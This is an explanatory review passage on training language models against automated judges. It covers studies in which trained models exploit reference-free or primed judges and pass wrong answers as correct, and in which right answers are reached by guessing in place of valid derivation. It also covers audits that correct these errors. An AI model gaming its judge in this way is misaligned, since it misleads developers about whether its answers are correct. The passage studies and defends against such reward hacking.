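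An answer key can cause false rejects too. On NQ-open, text matching rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a later check counted as right. The model ended up answering "I don't know" to every question in four of the six Qwen runs with the key and in one of the two runs where the judge had the reference. The table leaves out all five. Llama finished below its untrained score with text matching but above it when the judge had the same references, perhaps because the judge could recognize a correct answer in different words.

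#### When the reference is missing

On mathematics problems, training a model against a judge that has no reference answer can make the judge's verdicts almost useless as a measure of correctness. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small model judge its own answers to grade-school problems, then trained it on those verdicts. The model could not write out its reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers it judged correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the answer key, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's overestimate of accuracy did not grow.

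The size of the possible overestimate depends on how often the model is right. If a is the model's accuracy, the judge's pass rate is

a × (share of correct answers passed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers passed).

If a model's true accuracy is a, the judge's pass rate can exceed it by at most 1 − a, which happens when the judge passes everything. In Zhou's main experiment, the limit was about 80 percentage points and the overestimate was 74. When the model could write out its reasoning, its accuracy before training was 84% and the overestimate after training was 9 points.

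Making the judge commit to its own answer before grading cut the share of wrong answers it passed from 72% to about 1%. But the judge could solve about 93% of these problems, and a judge that can't solve the problem would still need an expert's answer.

A model can learn to exploit a judge even when the judge holds a reference answer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) primed models with faulty behaviour before training them against such judges. The models learned to exploit the judges in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, even though the judges the researchers measured were 93% to 99% accurate on the model's ordinary answers. The researchers saw no exploitation on easy problems or in unprimed runs.

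### Does the gap matter, or the judge's own ability?

A weak judge might fail because it is less capable than the model it trains, or because it is bad at the task. Wang (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* by training models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against different judges, in 12 pairings. The task was again grade-school mathematics, and no judge had a reference.

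In one comparison, the smaller model trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge and the larger model against a 7-billion-parameter one. The share of wrong answers that the 3-billion judge rejected halved after about 26 training steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge, and eventually fell by 82%, compared with 41%. The 3-billion judge had the larger lead over its model, so it should have held up better if the size of that lead were what mattered.

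Across the 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones before training declined less (a correlation of −0.69). The decline was more weakly correlated with the gap (−0.30), and that correlation could be due to chance. But 12 pairings were too few to rule out either explanation. Size alone predicted the decline poorly, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers declined by 37%, 67% and 85%.

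Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than 4 points in any pairing. When Wang used the correct answers as the reward, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller model had no detectable gain even with that reward, so the judges were not the only obstacle to improvement.

An expert's answer improves a judge's ability on a question without making the judge larger. If that ability matters more than the gap between the judge and the model it trains, a reference could protect even a judge that is far behind. Wang's experiment can't confirm this because only one judge was smaller than its model, and that judge could solve 58.5% of the problems, close to the model's 61%.

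### Right answers reached by wrong methods

Even a perfect answer key checks only the final answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examined how 11 models reached their answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The researchers looked for solutions that used guessing or a search in place of a valid derivation at an essential step. They accepted methods that differed from the reference if those methods established the answer.

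A panel of AI judges flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. On the competition and exam questions, the share of a model's correct answers that came from flagged solutions ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

These figures are uncertain. In a sample that specialists had labelled, the panel missed 39% of the illegitimate solutions and wrongly flagged 17% of the legitimate ones. The researchers treat their figures as lower bounds because the panel flagged slightly fewer solutions than the specialists did. But if those error rates held everywhere, the panel would flag too many solutions whenever the true share of illegitimate ones was below about 30%. Those rates clearly don't hold everywhere, since the panel flagged so few textbook solutions.

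Whether a method is illegitimate also depends on what the question is for. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model estimated their size and tried nearby primes until the product matched. The answer is certainly right, because a number has only one set of prime factors. This method is fine for someone who just needs the primes, but it skips the number theory that the question was meant to test.

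Ren and colleagues tested finished models, so the audit doesn't show that training causes such shortcuts. But a reward based only on the final answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as a sound derivation. For the telephone lease, taking seven-eighths of $9,000 also gives $7,875, and a system rewarded for that method would probably get the next lease wrong.

When the researchers told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and let them decline to answer, the share of correct answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3% under the strictest instructions. The share that was both correct and legitimate fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. The models declined 22.5% of the questions, so the instructions removed many unsupported answers but also some good ones.

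### Auditing what the judge passes

In the opening example, correct answers and passed errors grew in the same proportion. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when the errors grow faster. They divide answers into correct ones, wrong ones that pass and wrong ones that fail. For each group, imagine an arrow showing which change to the model's parameters would raise the group's probability fastest in proportional terms. Call the arrows g, h and n respectively, and let q be the share of passed answers that are wrong. In their idealized model of training, q grows exactly when

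(h − g) · (g − n) + q‖h − g‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over failed ones also favours the passed errors over the correct answers. It can also be negative, which slows or reverses the growth of the passed errors. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q if the arrows stay the same, so errors can help produce more errors.

Developers can't tell from the training record alone, however detailed it is, whether the answers the judge passes are correct. Training proceeds identically whether a passed answer is right or wrong, because the judge's verdict is the same. More verdicts from the same judge don't help, so someone has to check some of the passed answers independently.

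Moya and colleagues tested such audits with a small language model that had to replace digits according to a set of rules. The automatic checker looked at only part of each answer. Before training, the model gave some correct answers and some wrong ones that the checker would pass. After ordinary training, 99.4% of its answers passed but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited every passed answer and used the results to correct the training, 97.2% of the model's answers were correct. When they audited only a random quarter of the passed answers, 95.2% were correct.

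The correction reduces the errors that audits find without slowing the rise in the pass rate. If the judge passes every correct answer, the pass rate is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but passed, so reducing the wrong answers that pass without lowering the pass rate must increase the share of correct answers. This reasoning fails if the judge rejects some correct answers, as judges with incomplete or faulty keys often do.

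The test also suited partial auditing because the audits were always right and the errors were similar, so correcting some could reduce the rest. Experts would make mistakes and take much longer. Each of Yue and Vance's training runs used up to 30,720 judge verdicts. If half of the judged answers passed and experts audited a quarter of those that passed, a run of that size would need 3,840 audits. At ten minutes each, they would take one expert 16 full-time weeks, though repeated answers would need only one check.
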